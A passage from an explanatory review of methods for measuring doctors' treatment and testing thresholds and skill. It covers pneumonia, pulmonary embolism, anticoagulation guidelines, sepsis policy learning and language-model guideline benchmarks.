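In the data, radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. Differences in skill accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78 per cent of the variation in missed cases, so preference evidently matters more for diagnosis rates than for missed cases. The rest of the variation can't simply be attributed to preference, though, because skill and preference are connected. Gentzkow told SIEPR that some doctors find diagnosis hard and diagnose many patients because they "just aren't sure". The most skilled radiologists tended to be older and more experienced, and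 they spent longer on their reports but wrote shorter ones.

The number of patients who return with pneumonia is an imperfect measure of missed cases. Some patients whose pneumonia was missed will have recovered at home or gone to another hospital, and some who returned may have caught it after the X-ray. Random assignment should spread these errors fairly evenly across radiologists, so they probably distort the total number of missed cases more than the comparison between radiologists.

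The researchers conclude that making doctors' practice uniform could backfire. In the invented trauma example, if a hospital told Doctor B to transfer only 180 patients, as Doctor A does, Doctor B would have to keep back nearly half of the patients who look worrying without knowing which of them were severely injured. The number of severely injured patients missed would rise from 30 to about 63 out of 100. A more exact definition of "severe" wouldn't help much either, because Doctor B's difficulty is recognising severe injuries.

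### Results seen only for tested patients

Pneumonia eventually becomes apparent, but many conditions never do, or do so only when the patient dies. For these conditions, researchers know who was ill only among the patients a doctor chose to test. Doctors test the patients they are worried about, so the tested patients don't represent the rest well.

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016), in *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, faced this problem with pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in the lungs. They used 1.9 million emergency visits between 2000 and 2009 by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. Doctors sent 3.8 per cent of these patients for a CT scan of the chest, and 6.9 per cent of the scans were positive. The records don't show which unscanned patients had clots. Abaluck and colleagues cite an official estimate, based on autopsies,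 that doctors fail to diagnose about half of all pulmonary embolisms.

They solved this by looking at the patients whom each doctor only just decided to scan. If a doctor scans everyone with more than a 3 per cent chance of a positive result, the share of all their scans that come back positive could be almost anything above 3 per cent, depending on how ill the patients are. Among patients who barely qualified, it should be 3 per cent. To find these patients, the researchers used the recorded characteristics to estimate how likely each patient was to have a scan, and took the tenth of scanned patients with the lowest estimates. Something not in the records must have tipped the doctor towards scanning them, presumably only just.

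The average threshold was a 5.6 per cent chance of a positive scan, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points across doctors. This includes false positives, which make a large difference when the risk is so low. Abaluck and colleagues assume that the scan detects 83 per cent of clots and wrongly flags 4 per cent of patients without one. On those assumptions, 56 positive results in 1,000 patients would be about 17 real clots and 39 false alarms, and the average threshold for actually having a clot would be only about 2 per cent.

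Whether doctors scan too much also depends on the false-positive rate. At a rate of 4 per cent, the optimal threshold for scanning is a 6.2 per cent chance of a positive scan, and an estimated 84 per cent of doctors scan too readily. With no false positives, the optimal threshold is 1.5 per cent, and the average doctor scans too little. The 4 per cent figure comes from what the researchers believe is the only study of the false-positive rate.

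Skill mattered more than the threshold in this case. Doctors gave too much weight to conditions whose symptoms resemble those of a clot, such as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition), and too little to the patient's history.

| Patients | Share scanned | Share of scans positive |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital in the past 30 days | 4.7% | 19.8% |
| Not admitted in the past 30 days | 3.8% | 6.6% |
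| With chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| Without it | 3.6% | 7.4% |

Doctors also scanned Black patients less often than others (3.1 against 3.9 per cent), although a larger share of Black patients' scans were positive. Abaluck and colleagues estimate that if no doctor scanned too readily, the number of scans would halve and their net benefit would rise by 60 per cent. They estimate that the net benefit would rise by more than 300 per cent if doctors kept their thresholds but weighed the risk factors correctly.

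Even with test results, the method can't distinguish a low threshold from an overestimate of patients' risk, as with the simulated doctor who overrated a test. The same problem arises within a group of patients. Doctors may scan people with lung disease more because they overestimate the risk or because they care more about finding a clot in someone whose lungs are already weak. The researchers found no obvious reason to think that a diagnosis was worth more in the groups doctors favoured, but the scan results can't rule that out.

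The method also assumes that every doctor's unrecorded information is equally informative. This is awkward in a study of how doctors differ, since a more perceptive doctor would notice more that isn't in the records. When the researchers let this vary between doctors, the results hardly changed.

Machine-learning researchers have the same problem when they train a model to predict disease from past test results. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) point out in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* that untested patients may differ from tested ones in unrecorded ways as well as recorded ones. A risk calculator trained only on tested patients could therefore be wrong for untested patients, and any threshold expressed on its scale would then be wrong too.

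### What follows from weaker assumptions

The studies of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism rely on models that assume a particular form for doctors' unrecorded information. They also assume that a doctor values a correct diagnosis equally for every patient. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) examines what can be concluded without knowing the doctor's values or what the doctor noticed.

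Without any restrictions, a researcher cannot detect a doctor's mistakes from recorded decisions. If every recorded characteristic may affect how much the doctor cares about a diagnosis, some set of values will justify almost any pattern of testing. If the untested patients could have any rate of disease, the doctor may have correctly judged that none of them was ill. Rambachan proves that a researcher needs two things to detect a mistake: a list of characteristics that should affect the doctor's estimate of risk but not the doctor's values, and some limit on how high or low the rate of disease among untested patients could be.

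The limit can come from the results of a colleague who tests more. Suppose a hospital assigns patients to two doctors at random and the scans are always accurate. Of every 100 recently hospitalised patients, Dr Young scans 10 and finds 4 clots, while Dr Zeller scans 50 and finds 10. Both doctors see the same mix of patients, so at least about 10 in every 100 of Dr Young's must also have a clot. Dr Young found only 4, so at least about 6 of the 90 unscanned patients (6.7 per cent) have one.

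Suppose also that Dr Young scans some patients with lung disease and finds clots in 5 per cent of them. If a doctor scans exactly those patients whose risk is above a single threshold, the average risk must be above that threshold in any scanned group and below it in any unscanned group. Dr Young's threshold would then have to be both under 5 per cent and over 6.7 per cent, which is impossible. Dr Young must therefore be misjudging some patients' risk, whatever the doctor noticed in the examination, unless finding a clot is worth less in recently hospitalised patients than in those with lung disease.

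When a doctor passes this test, the same comparison gives a range for the threshold. If the lowest rate of disease in any scanned group is 5 per cent, and the unscanned patients in some other group have a rate of at least 2 per cent, the threshold lies between 2 and 5 per cent. As in the two-step diagnosis, the researcher can narrow the range only with better data or stronger assumptions.

Rambachan applied the test to judges in New York City who decided between 2008 and 2013 whether to release defendants awaiting trial. At least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting whether a released defendant would come back to court, mainly by responding too little to the difference between defendants at very low and very high risk. This figure is a minimum, because a judge can pass the test and still predict badly. Doctors' decisions have the same structure, but the figure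 for judges cannot be used to estimate how many doctors would fail.

### Giving doctors the probability

Vignette studies, in which doctors decide what to do about invented patients, can also separate threshold from skill, and they don't need outcome data. If the researcher sets the probability of disease and the doctors accept it, differences in their decisions reflect their thresholds rather than their skill at estimating that probability.

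In *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015) showed 200 American and Swiss clinicians web-based vignettes in which the probability of disease varied at random. They asked each clinician whether to rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. The answers give two thresholds for each disease. Below the test threshold, most clinicians dismiss the disease without testing, and above the treatment threshold, most treat it without testing.

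| Disease | Threshold | US clinicians | Swiss clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | Test | 4.5% | 32% |
| Influenza | Treatment | 55% | 68% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | Test | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | Treatment | 76% | 58% |
| Pneumonia | Treatment | 48% | 64% |

(The journal published a correction to the paper soon afterwards.)

Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, including heart attacks. Doctors in both countries wanted tests over a wider range of probabilities for it than for influenza, which makes sense because mistakes in either direction are more dangerous. The countries differed most in testing for influenza. The researchers set the probabilities, so that difference is hard to attribute to Swiss doctors underestimating the risk. Ebell and colleagues suggest that the countries' health systems may explain it. Chance could account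 for several of the smaller differences, including the one for pneumonia.

The method depends on doctors using the probability they are given. A doctor who reads about a swollen calf and a 5 per cent chance of a clot may give more weight to the swelling than to the percentage. The researchers couldn't easily interpret the results from two of the five scenarios, on deep vein clots and urinary infections, perhaps because of poor wording.

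In *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, published five years earlier, Boland and Lehmann asked 58 glaucoma specialists about 50 invented patients with raised eye pressure, which can lead to glaucoma and blindness. They showed the specialists each patient's risk factors but deliberately withheld the five-year risk of glaucoma they had calculated from those factors. They argue that doctors who can't put a figure on a patient's risk may still be good at recognising whether it is above or below their own threshold.

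Their method also lets doctors be unsure. The specialists answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely No" to "Definitely Yes", and the researchers grouped the answers into no, unsure and yes. For each doctor, they fitted two S-shaped curves with the same slope. One gives the probability of answering at least "unsure" at each level of risk, and the other gives the probability of answering "yes":

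log-odds of at least "unsure" = a + b × risk

log-odds of "yes" = c + b × risk.

The threshold is the risk at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The log-odds of "no" are −(a + b × risk), and setting these equal to the log-odds of "yes" gives

threshold = −(a + c) ÷ 2b.

A doctor's threshold is halfway between the risks at which the two curves cross 50 per cent. If a doctor stops saying "no" to most patients at a risk of 12 per cent and starts saying "yes" to most at 28 per cent, the threshold is 20 per cent.

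The average threshold was 23 per cent, but the most common values were between 10 and 20, close to the 10 per cent that a decision analysis had recommended and the 15 per cent that experts had suggested. The average was higher partly because of three doctors who never recommended treatment. The researchers set these doctors' thresholds halfway between the highest risk in the study and 100 per cent, which is at least 50 per cent. Without them, the average would be 21.5 per cent or lower. The researchers excluded two other doctors who treated everyone with an eye pressure above 21, because their cut-off was for pressure, not risk.

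Because the specialists had to judge the risk themselves, their answers again reflect both their thresholds and their skill. But the vignettes present every doctor with the same patients and the same facts, which never happens in hospital records. Vignettes should include percentages if a panel plans to print one in a guideline, because the panel needs to know how doctors respond to them, but should leave them out if the panel wants to describe ordinary practice.

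### The same doctors in a simulation and at work

Vignettes are useful only if doctors' thresholds on paper are related to their thresholds at work. The survey on blood clots gave reason to doubt this, since doctors called a 5 per cent risk high but prescribed heparin at far lower risks. Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026) tested the relationship directly for trauma transfers in *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, using a simulation much closer to real work than a written case.

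The researchers built an online game in which an emergency physician runs a shift at a hospital that isn't a trauma centre. Each physician had 45 minutes to treat 13 patients with severe injuries, 13 with minor injuries and 10 included as a distraction. Vital signs changed every ten seconds, and neglected patients could die. The researchers then obtained records of the injured patients whom the same physicians had treated between January 2021 and October 2024. Following American College of Surgeons guidelines, they counted a transfer as correct if the patient's injuries were severe and incorrect if they were minor.

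Each physician's two signal detection numbers come from four rates. The hit rate is the share of patients with severe injuries whom the physician transferred, and the miss rate is the share whom the physician kept. Among patients with minor injuries, the share transferred is the false alarm rate and the share kept is the correct rejection rate.

Perceptual sensitivity = ln(hits ÷ misses) + ln(rejections ÷ false alarms)

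Criterion = ln(rejections ÷ false alarms)

Mohan and colleagues call the criterion the "decisional threshold". They calculate it using only the patients with minor injuries, and a higher value means the physician transfers fewer of them.

| | Simulation | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Severe injuries transferred | 84% | 2 of 9 a year |
| Minor injuries transferred | 37% | 15 of 579 a year |
| Median perceptual sensitivity | 1.9 | 2.44 |
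| Median criterion | 0.47 | 3.38 |

The physicians could tell severe from minor injuries reasonably well both in the game and at work, but they were far more reluctant to transfer patients at work. For measuring thresholds, it matters more whether the physicians who were most reluctant in the game were also the most reluctant at work. Among the 38 with usable records, there was no clear correlation between physicians' criteria in the two settings (0.22, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.12 to 0.51). Perceptual sensitivity didn't correlate in the whole group either. It did among physicians who saw at least ten severe injuries a year (0.46, 0.07 to 0.76), but not among those who saw fewer (−0.26, −0.87 to 0.50).

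The researchers wanted 64 physicians, but only 60 of the 180 they invited agreed to take part, and only 45 played the game. The interval for the criteria includes correlations of 0.4 to 0.6, the size the researchers were looking for, so there may be a moderate match that the study was too small to detect.

Small numbers of patients also make perceptual sensitivity hard to measure at work. For a physician who transfers two of nine severe injuries, one more transfer would raise the hit rate from 22 to 33 per cent. But small numbers can't explain the mismatch in the criteria, because the typical physician saw hundreds of minor injuries a year. The criterion is less certain in the game, where physicians completed about 20 of the 26 injury cases on average. Even there, they treated similar minor injuries consistently, with a reliability of 0.80 (where 1 is perfect), so noise would weaken a strong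 correlation but not hide it.

Mohan and colleagues suggest that the game may have made transfers too easy. To speed up play, they cut the number of possible tests and treatments from about 250 in an earlier version to 25, which removed much of the friction in deciding where a patient should go. At work, a physician may have to persuade another hospital to accept the patient and then wait for an ambulance. If transfers are much harder to arrange at some hospitals than at others, the criterion estimated from the records partly measures that difficulty.

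The criterion also isn't the threshold a guideline would need. By the formula above, Doctor A's criterion in the earlier example is 2.2 and Doctor B's is 0.85, although both transfer patients at a 20 per cent risk. Doctor B seems readier to transfer only because more of the minor injuries look worrying to Doctor B.

The mix of patients also matters. Half of the injured patients in the game had severe injuries, compared with about 1.5 per cent at work. If we assume the bell-like (logistic) curves that the formulas imply, and physicians who know how common severe injuries are, the medians put the typical physician's criterion at a probability of severe injury of roughly 9 per cent at work and 40 per cent in the game. Measured as a probability, the threshold was higher in the game, the opposite of what the criteria suggest. More likely, the physicians didn't adjust fully to a shift with so many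 badly injured patients, in which case neither figure is a threshold that they apply in both settings.

The difference in patient mix applied to every physician, so it can explain why the two criteria were so far apart but not why the physicians' order changed. The order would change only if some physicians adjusted more than others or faced different obstacles at work. The researchers interviewed 12 physicians about the game, which was too few to find out whether either happened.

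This study of 38 doctors means that anyone who reports a group's threshold should say where they measured it and with which patients, though a single study doesn't prove that thresholds never carry over from one setting to another. Physicians who transferred 84 per cent of severe injuries in the game typically transferred two out of nine severely injured patients at work, where they had to pick those nine out of almost 600 injured patients and then arrange the transfer. This gap suggests that a sharper definition of "severe" would do little by itself to change trauma transfers.

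## When common practice should not be copied

A hospital could measure its doctors' threshold correctly and still be wrong to adopt it, because it would also adopt any faults in their practice, as the Stanford statin researchers warned. Finding those faults requires evidence, independent of the doctors' decisions, about how a treatment affects patients. For blood thinners in atrial fibrillation, randomised trials provide that evidence. Even so, the economists who used those trials initially concluded that doctors should follow the guideline more closely, but later concluded that following it strictly might be worse than treating patients at random.

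### The stroke score and the doctors who ignored it

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that makes a stroke about five times as likely. Warfarin, long the standard blood thinner, prevents about two thirds of these strokes but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding. American guidelines of 2006 and 2008 based treatment on a stroke-risk score called CHADS2, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for a previous stroke. The guidelines recommended a blood thinner at two points or more, aspirin at zero, and either at one. This cut-off is precise, so doctors who departed from it either didn't know about it or disagreed with it.

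In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (2020), Abaluck, Agha and colleagues studied 113,270 patients newly diagnosed in the US Veterans Health Administration between 2002 and 2013. They searched the notes of nearly 5,800 doctors for each one's first mention of the stroke-risk score. Before that mention, doctors treated about half of their patients, almost regardless of the score. Afterwards, doctors treated 4.9 percentage points fewer of the low-scoring patients and 1.6 points more of the high-scoring ones, but still departed from the guideline in more than 40 per cent of cases. A policy learned from these records would therefore give stroke risk very little weight.

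To judge the departures, the researchers needed to know how much each patient could expect to benefit from treatment. They used eight trials that had randomly assigned patients to receive a blood thinner or not. Because assignment was random, the difference in stroke rates between the two arms estimates the drug's effect among patients of a given kind. A machine-learning method called a causal forest repeatedly divided the patients into groups in which the drug's effect differed, then averaged the results. The researchers checked that effects estimated from some of the trials predicted the effects in others. Then they gave each veteran the estimate for trial patients with the same characteristics.

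In the 2021 version of the paper, the drug reduced the one-year risk of stroke by 4 percentage points for patients near the bottom of the range and by 10 points for patients near the top. Doctors were hardly more likely to treat patients near the top, and they chose about as well as if they had picked at random. Some patients stood to gain more than their score suggested, but doctors responded to this even less than to the score. Differences in benefit that the researchers could measure therefore didn't explain the departures.

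The estimate of how many strokes a better rule would prevent has changed with each version. The table shows how many more strokes the rule would prevent than doctors' actual decisions did, for a given number of bleeds.

| Version | Following the existing score strictly | Following the best rule the researchers could build |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 13% | 47% |
| July 2021 | 18% | 24% |
| November 2022 | 14% | 22% |

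The 47 per cent figure came from ranking patients by strokes prevented per bleed caused. When Abaluck and colleagues ranked patients by strokes prevented alone, they got 38 per cent. In the later versions, they found no conclusive evidence in the trials that the drug caused more bleeding in some patients than in others. Their best rule used only the differences in stroke benefit that held up across trials. By 2022, they had more than halved their original estimate.

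### What the doctors may have known

A doctor may have a good reason to withhold warfarin that is missing from both the score and the trial data. The patient may forget tablets, fall often or be too frail to survive a bleed. Abaluck and colleagues respond that the trials recorded the characteristics that experts thought would matter. They also added information from the veterans' records that predicts whether a patient will take the medicine, bleed or fall. After they accounted for the estimated treatment effects, this information explained very little of the doctors' choices.

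Other research makes hidden knowledge a less likely explanation. In one study, 93 per cent of patients who were offered warfarin took it, so patients' refusals probably don't explain much. In another, doctors' estimates of how often warfarin causes bleeding in the brain were more than ten times the research-based figure. A doctor who overestimates the harm that much will withhold the drug from people who need it, even if his or her values are sensible.

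None of this can rule out that doctors acted on knowledge nobody wrote down. Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (*A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, 2021) used Swedish records to compare how closely doctors and their close relatives followed 63 medication guidelines with how closely other patients did. Abaluck and colleagues take the results to suggest that experts depart from guidelines even for themselves and their families. Such departures are hard to attribute to ignorance or indifference, but they could still be mistakes, since the Swedish study didn't directly link them to patients' health.

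### How the conclusion changed

In *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025) examined bleeding more closely in the same veterans and trials. They estimated that 5.0 per cent of the veterans would have a bleed without treatment, compared with 2.7 per cent of the untreated patients in the trials. The trials had mostly enrolled people who were unlikely to bleed, and they were too small to show in which patients the drug made bleeding worse. The veterans with the most to gain from treatment also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding.

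The value of the stroke score then depends on whether the drug causes the same amount of extra bleeding whatever the patient's stroke benefit, or more in people already prone to bleed. Nobody has measured this well. An invented example has two kinds of patient. In every 100 high-scoring patients, the drug prevents six strokes, and nine patients would bleed without it. In every 100 low-scoring patients, it prevents three strokes, and three patients would bleed without it. On average, the drug causes two extra bleeds per 100 patients.

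| Who gets the drug | Strokes prevented | Extra bleeds, if the same for everyone | Extra bleeds, if proportional to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 high-scoring patients | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 high-scoring and 50 low-scoring | 4.5 | 2 | 2 |

If the harm is the same for everyone, treating by score prevents three strokes per bleed, while treating at random prevents 2.25. If the harm is proportional to risk, treating by score prevents two strokes per bleed, fewer than treating at random.

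Abaluck and colleagues used the records to estimate how doctors weigh stroke benefit against bleeding risk, then simulated a population of such doctors. If the drug's harm is unrelated to its benefit, none of the simulated doctors did better than the score. If harm is proportional to bleeding risk, more than 90 per cent did. The doctors' reluctance to treat some high-scoring patients therefore seems mistaken under the first assumption but sensible under the second.

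The trials offer weak evidence for the second assumption. Among trial patients who took a blood thinner, those with a higher predicted bleeding risk bled more. Among those who didn't take one, the prediction did not help identify who would bleed, which is a reason to doubt that it measures how likely people are to bleed without treatment.

A cautious panel could compare each rule's worse result under the two assumptions and choose the rule for which that result is best. Abaluck and colleagues prove that, when benefit and bleeding risk rise together, such a rule should select patients whose average bleeding risk equals that of the whole population. The rule then causes the same number of bleeds under either assumption.

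They also pooled all the doctors' decisions and ranked patients by how likely doctors were to treat them. Chan, one of the researchers, reports in a talk abstract that this ranking performs better than strict adherence to known guidelines. This approach is close to learning a policy from demonstrations, so copying common practice may be better here than enforcing the written rule. The researchers call following common practice imperfect, and nobody has yet shown that it improves patients' health.

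These comparisons concern which patients to treat rather than how many. In the invented example, the drug prevents six strokes and causes at most three bleeds in every 100 high-scoring patients. If a stroke and a bleed are equally bad, all high-scoring patients should take the drug, and so should the low-scoring patients. The records are also old, and fewer than 2 per cent of these veterans took the newer blood thinners, which may cause less bleeding than warfarin.

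### When the written number is at fault

The CHADS2 guideline may give wrong advice because it leaves out bleeding. Other written cut-offs may be in the wrong place because somebody chose a number that was easy to remember. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues looked for signs of this in death rates in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025).

They reason that a patient's underlying risk should change smoothly as a blood test gets worse. Suppose the risk of death without treatment is 10 per cent at a test result of 2, 20 per cent at 4 and 30 per cent at 6, and the risk with treatment is 15 per cent whatever the result. Doctors should start treating at 3, where the untreated risk reaches 15 per cent. If they wait until 6, the death rate will climb to nearly 30 per cent just below 6 and drop to 15 per cent at 6. Patients between 3 and 6 die more often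 than they need to, and the drop shows where treatment starts.

To find such drops, the researchers used a generalised additive model, which estimates a separate risk curve for each measurement and adds the curves together. They built the curves from decision trees because trees can represent sudden jumps that a smoother method would miss. They tested each curve for jumps and for places where the risk rises and falls again. The data included three collections of intensive care records from one American hospital system, covering roughly three decades, and the latest collection has 76,540 hospital stays.

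One of the clearest patterns involved creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In the latest records, the risk of death was highest at moderately raised levels, between 3 and 5 mg/dL, and fell sharply at higher levels. Doctors' use of continuous dialysis, which does the kidneys' work, rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues infer that dialysis was saving the sickest patients and that doctors could help more people by offering it at lower creatinine levels.

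That inference may be wrong. People on long-term dialysis can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill. The patients above 6 may include many whose kidneys failed years ago and who came into intensive care for something less dangerous, which could explain the drop in deaths. Even if dialysis saves patients at 6, it might do little for patients at 3, who would still face its risks. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that establishing cause would take prospective studies, that intensive care may not represent other settings, and that some apparent jumps may come from having few patients at extreme values. The method is more useful for finding cut-offs to re-examine than for setting new ones.

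Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother in the later records, although the one at 80 remained. Thresholds learned from the earliest records would therefore reflect habits that the hospital has since dropped.

### Making a bias official

Doctors sometimes, for no good reason, require a higher risk before treating one group of patients than another. In one fairly well-measured case, a study of CT scans for lung clots found that doctors scanned Black patients less often than others, although a larger share of Black patients' scans were positive. A policy learned from those records with race as an input would recommend fewer scans for Black patients. A doctor's habit is much harder for colleagues to challenge once a hospital's software recommends it.

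Removing race from the inputs may not be enough, because a flexible model can partly reconstruct it from details such as a patient's address or insurance. The model that best predicts doctors' decisions will also best reproduce their bias. Fitting a single risk threshold to all patients could do less harm. If doctors act at 4 per cent risk for one group and at 8 per cent for another, that threshold will usually fall between the two, and using it for both groups would remove the difference. But anyone who saw only the threshold would not know that doctors had treated the groups differently.

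Age is a more doubtful case. In October 2020, Abaluck and colleagues reported that doctors were much less likely to give blood thinners to older patients, although the drugs prevented roughly the same number of strokes per bleed at every age. The CHADS2 score adds a point at 75, while a policy learned from the doctors would in effect subtract one. Doctors seemed to be avoiding treating older patients without good reason, but that conclusion depended on knowing how much bleeding the drug causes at each age, which the 2025 version of the paper treats as unknown. The CT study's conclusion is better supported because the researchers could see what the scans found.

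### Learning from the better decisions only

A program could give more weight to decisions that turned out well instead of copying every doctor equally. Researchers have tried this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can cause dangerously low blood pressure (septic shock). Doctors treat it with antibiotics, fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a doctoral dissertation (Islam, 2026), describes a method called CCHAL that weights each decision in two ways. First, a program that predicts shock ranks each patient's record between 0 and 1, with higher ranks for better courses of illness. CCHAL uses that rank to assign credit to each decision in the record. The average credit in a record should roughly match its rank, and similar decisions about similar patients should get similar credit.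 A treatment that often appears in highly ranked records will therefore get credit wherever it occurs.

The second weight, importance, measures how much a decision matters. For each moment in a record, CCHAL finds the 15 most similar moments among patients who avoided shock and the 15 most similar among patients who didn't, all with the same initial level of risk. If doctors did much the same in both sets, the decision was probably routine and its importance is close to zero. If they acted differently, its importance is high. CCHAL then multiplies importance by the first weight, credit. A routine decision with a credit of 0.9 and an importance of 0.1 gets a combined weight of 0.09, while an important one with 0.6 and 0.8 gets 0.48, more than five times the influence. The program imitates only the decisions made for patients who avoided shock, and uses the others as a contrast when it infers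 what the doctors were trying to achieve.

Islam tested CCHAL on records from two American hospital systems and a public intensive care database. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.69 at Christiana Care, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier method. At the Mayo Clinic it was 0.67 compared with 0.65, and in the intensive care database both methods scored about 0.93. Removing either weight lowered the score on all three datasets.

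These scores measure how well the program predicted what clinicians did, not what happened to patients. That is an odd test for a method designed to avoid copying clinicians' poorer decisions, because a program that improved on those decisions would score lower. Islam also describes one patient for whom CCHAL recommended treatment about 65 minutes after arrival, seven hours before the doctor gave any. The patient's vital signs were already abnormal, so the advice may have been good. But a program that recommended early treatment for everyone would have done equally well on this patient.

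The definition of a bad outcome is also a problem. Patients with a matching diagnosis code counted as having septic shock if their blood pressure stayed low or if a doctor gave them any vasopressor. Giving a vasopressor before the pressure had stayed low for long could therefore put a patient in the group whose treatment the program learns to avoid.

### Whether good outcomes mark good decisions

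Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and sicker patients do worse, so a helpful treatment can look harmful. Suppose a treatment cuts the risk of shock from 30 to 20 per cent in moderately ill patients and from 80 to 60 per cent in severely ill ones. Doctors give it to 20 of 100 moderately ill patients and to 80 of 100 severely ill ones. On average, 52 of the 100 treated patients will develop shock, compared with 40 of the 100 untreated patients, even though the treatment lowers the risk for both groups.

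| Patients | Treated | Of these, went into shock | Untreated | Of these, went into shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 20 | 4 | 80 | 24 |
| Severely ill | 80 | 48 | 20 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 52 | 100 | 40 |

Treatment helps both kinds of patient, yet 52 per cent of treated patients go into shock, compared with 40 per cent of untreated patients. Doctors treated 44 per cent of the patients who avoided shock and 57 per cent of those who went into shock. A program that can't distinguish the two kinds of patient would count the lower treatment rate as good practice and learn to treat less often.

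CCHAL reduces the problem by comparing patients with similar measurements and the same initial risk group. But it has only 14 vital signs and laboratory results and two risk groups, and about 80 per cent of the readings are missing from the two hospital systems' records. A doctor at the bedside can see much more. Islam acknowledges, in discussing an earlier version of the method, that quality rankings may reflect differences between clinicians' patients.

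Records can also make high-risk patients look safe. In an old set of American pneumonia records, Lengerich and colleagues found that patients with a history of asthma had 20 per cent lower odds of dying than similar patients without one. They attribute this to more aggressive care. A program that predicts risk from those records would class people with asthma as low-risk, and might then recommend withholding the care that had kept them alive.

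In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure quality more fully than survival does. They used a language model to read the discharge summaries of intensive care patients with sepsis and score each patient's course from 1 to 5. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and the model's scores agreed with theirs about as well as the clinicians' scores agreed with one another.

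The researchers then used the scores to rank pairs of patients' treatment courses, so a course with a 5 ranked above one with a 3. They trained a neural network to give a reward for each four-hour period of treatment, so that the total would tend to be higher for the better course. Pairs had more weight in training if their scores were further apart and if the summaries described the sepsis treatment well. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to search for the policy with the highest expected reward, with five levels of fluids and five of vasopressors to choose from. Unlike a policy that only imitates doctors, this one can depart from what they usually do.

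In the test data, patients whose doctors had acted more like the policy tended to do better. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement with the policy was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week, a stronger association than for policies trained on survival or on standard severity scores. For deaths, the association was about as strong as for the policy trained on survival alone. The pattern was similar but weaker in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

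However, the scores measure how patients fared more than how well doctors chose. Under the language model's instructions, patients who died score 1 or 2, even if their death was "biologically inevitable", and survivors score 3 to 5. A doctor who did everything right for a dying patient therefore scores lower than one who made mistakes with a patient strong enough to survive them. The agreement with clinicians doesn't address this problem, because they used the same scale.

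The test of the policy has a similar weakness. The policy favours light treatment for less ill patients and moderate treatment for the rest, so the doctors who disagree with it most will often be giving large doses to patients who are getting worse. Tan and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but not for later changes in their condition, and describe the results as associations, not effects. Two of the outcomes also partly measure treatment. A day on vasopressors can't count as a day free of organ support, and shock counts as resolved only once the patient is stable without them.

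The researchers compared their policy with one that chose doses at random, and disagreement with the random policy had little consistent connection with outcomes. A stricter comparison would use a policy that always gives the lowest dose. If patients whose doctors departed most from that policy also did worst, the result would mostly reflect that doctors give more drugs to people who are dying.

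## How language models handle the vague parts of guidelines

The methods described so far start from doctors' recorded decisions. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can start from the guideline instead. A hospital can give a model the guideline's text and a description of a patient, then ask for the next step. If the recommendation depends on "high risk" and the text gives no cut-off, the model can still produce an answer, and the user may not notice that the model had to interpret the term. Researchers have built several large tests of how well models follow guidelines, but most of the questions leave no vague terms for the model to interpret.

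### Questions with the judgement already made

*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 55 decision trees from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American organisation that publishes cancer guidelines. The trees covered 17 common cancers, and any tree with a loop or an ambiguous end point was excluded. The heart guideline's angina chart would have been excluded too, because it contains a loop.

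A language model listed every path through each tree, and the researchers checked the lists by hand. Several models then wrote patient cases to fit the paths, and each question required choosing the tree's right end point for the patient. Filtering for quality left 7,747 of 16,000 questions. GPT-4.1 did best, with 64 per cent correct, and Meditron-7B, a medical model, did worst, with 17 per cent. When the researchers put the tree in the prompt, GPT-4.1 rose to 77 per cent and the top score was 78. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better.

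Li and colleagues excluded ambiguous end points but not vague conditions at the branches, so some judgement calls stayed in. One branch in a leukaemia tree depends on whether the patient is a candidate for a transplant, and two specialists could easily differ on that. But the sample question in the paper states outright that the patient "is not a transplant candidate". The model only has to find that sentence and take the matching branch. (The same question mentions a plan to give six cycles of arsenic trioxide and then asks for the next step, which turns out to be arsenic trioxide.)

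### From recommendations to code

In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned guidelines into computer programs. They started with 841 documents, mostly from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. GPT-5.4 picked out the recommendations and rewrote each one as a decision tree with conditions such as an age of 65 or more. A converter then turned each tree into a short program that takes a patient's details and returns the recommended action.

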